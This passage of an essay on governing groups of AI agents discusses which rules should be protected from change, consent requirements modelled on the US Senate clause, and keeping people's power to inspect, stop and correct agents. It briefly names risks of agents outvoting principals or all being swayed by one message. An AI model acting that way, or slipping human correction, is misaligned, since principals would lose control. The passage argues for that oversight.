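| Each principal's vote and guaranteed share | The consent of the principal who would lose it | A majority can gain by taking them |
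| People's power to inspect, stop and correct agents; limits on irreversible harm | Software and keys that agents don't control | One message or shared error can sway every agent |

Requiring the affected member's consent has a precedent in the US Constitution, which bars any amendment that deprives a state of its equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. A consent requirement protects a minority without making the rule permanent, because the member can give up the protection in return for something.

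Hardly any rule should be beyond everyone's power to change. A non-upgradeable contract may suit a narrow accounting rule, such as a fixed total of tokens, when the participants trust nobody to hold a key that could change it. It would be a mistake for safety rules, because people may need to correct the rules as much as they need to correct the agents.

Giving people the key is also risky. An administrator with as much power as the one in Schneider's charter could end the $40 guarantee more easily than six agents could. Several principals should therefore have to approve any change, and the software should record who approved it. *Governance by Design* calls for a review of the constitution after every governance incident, and the principals could use that review to decide whether a protected rule had prevented the harm or caused it.
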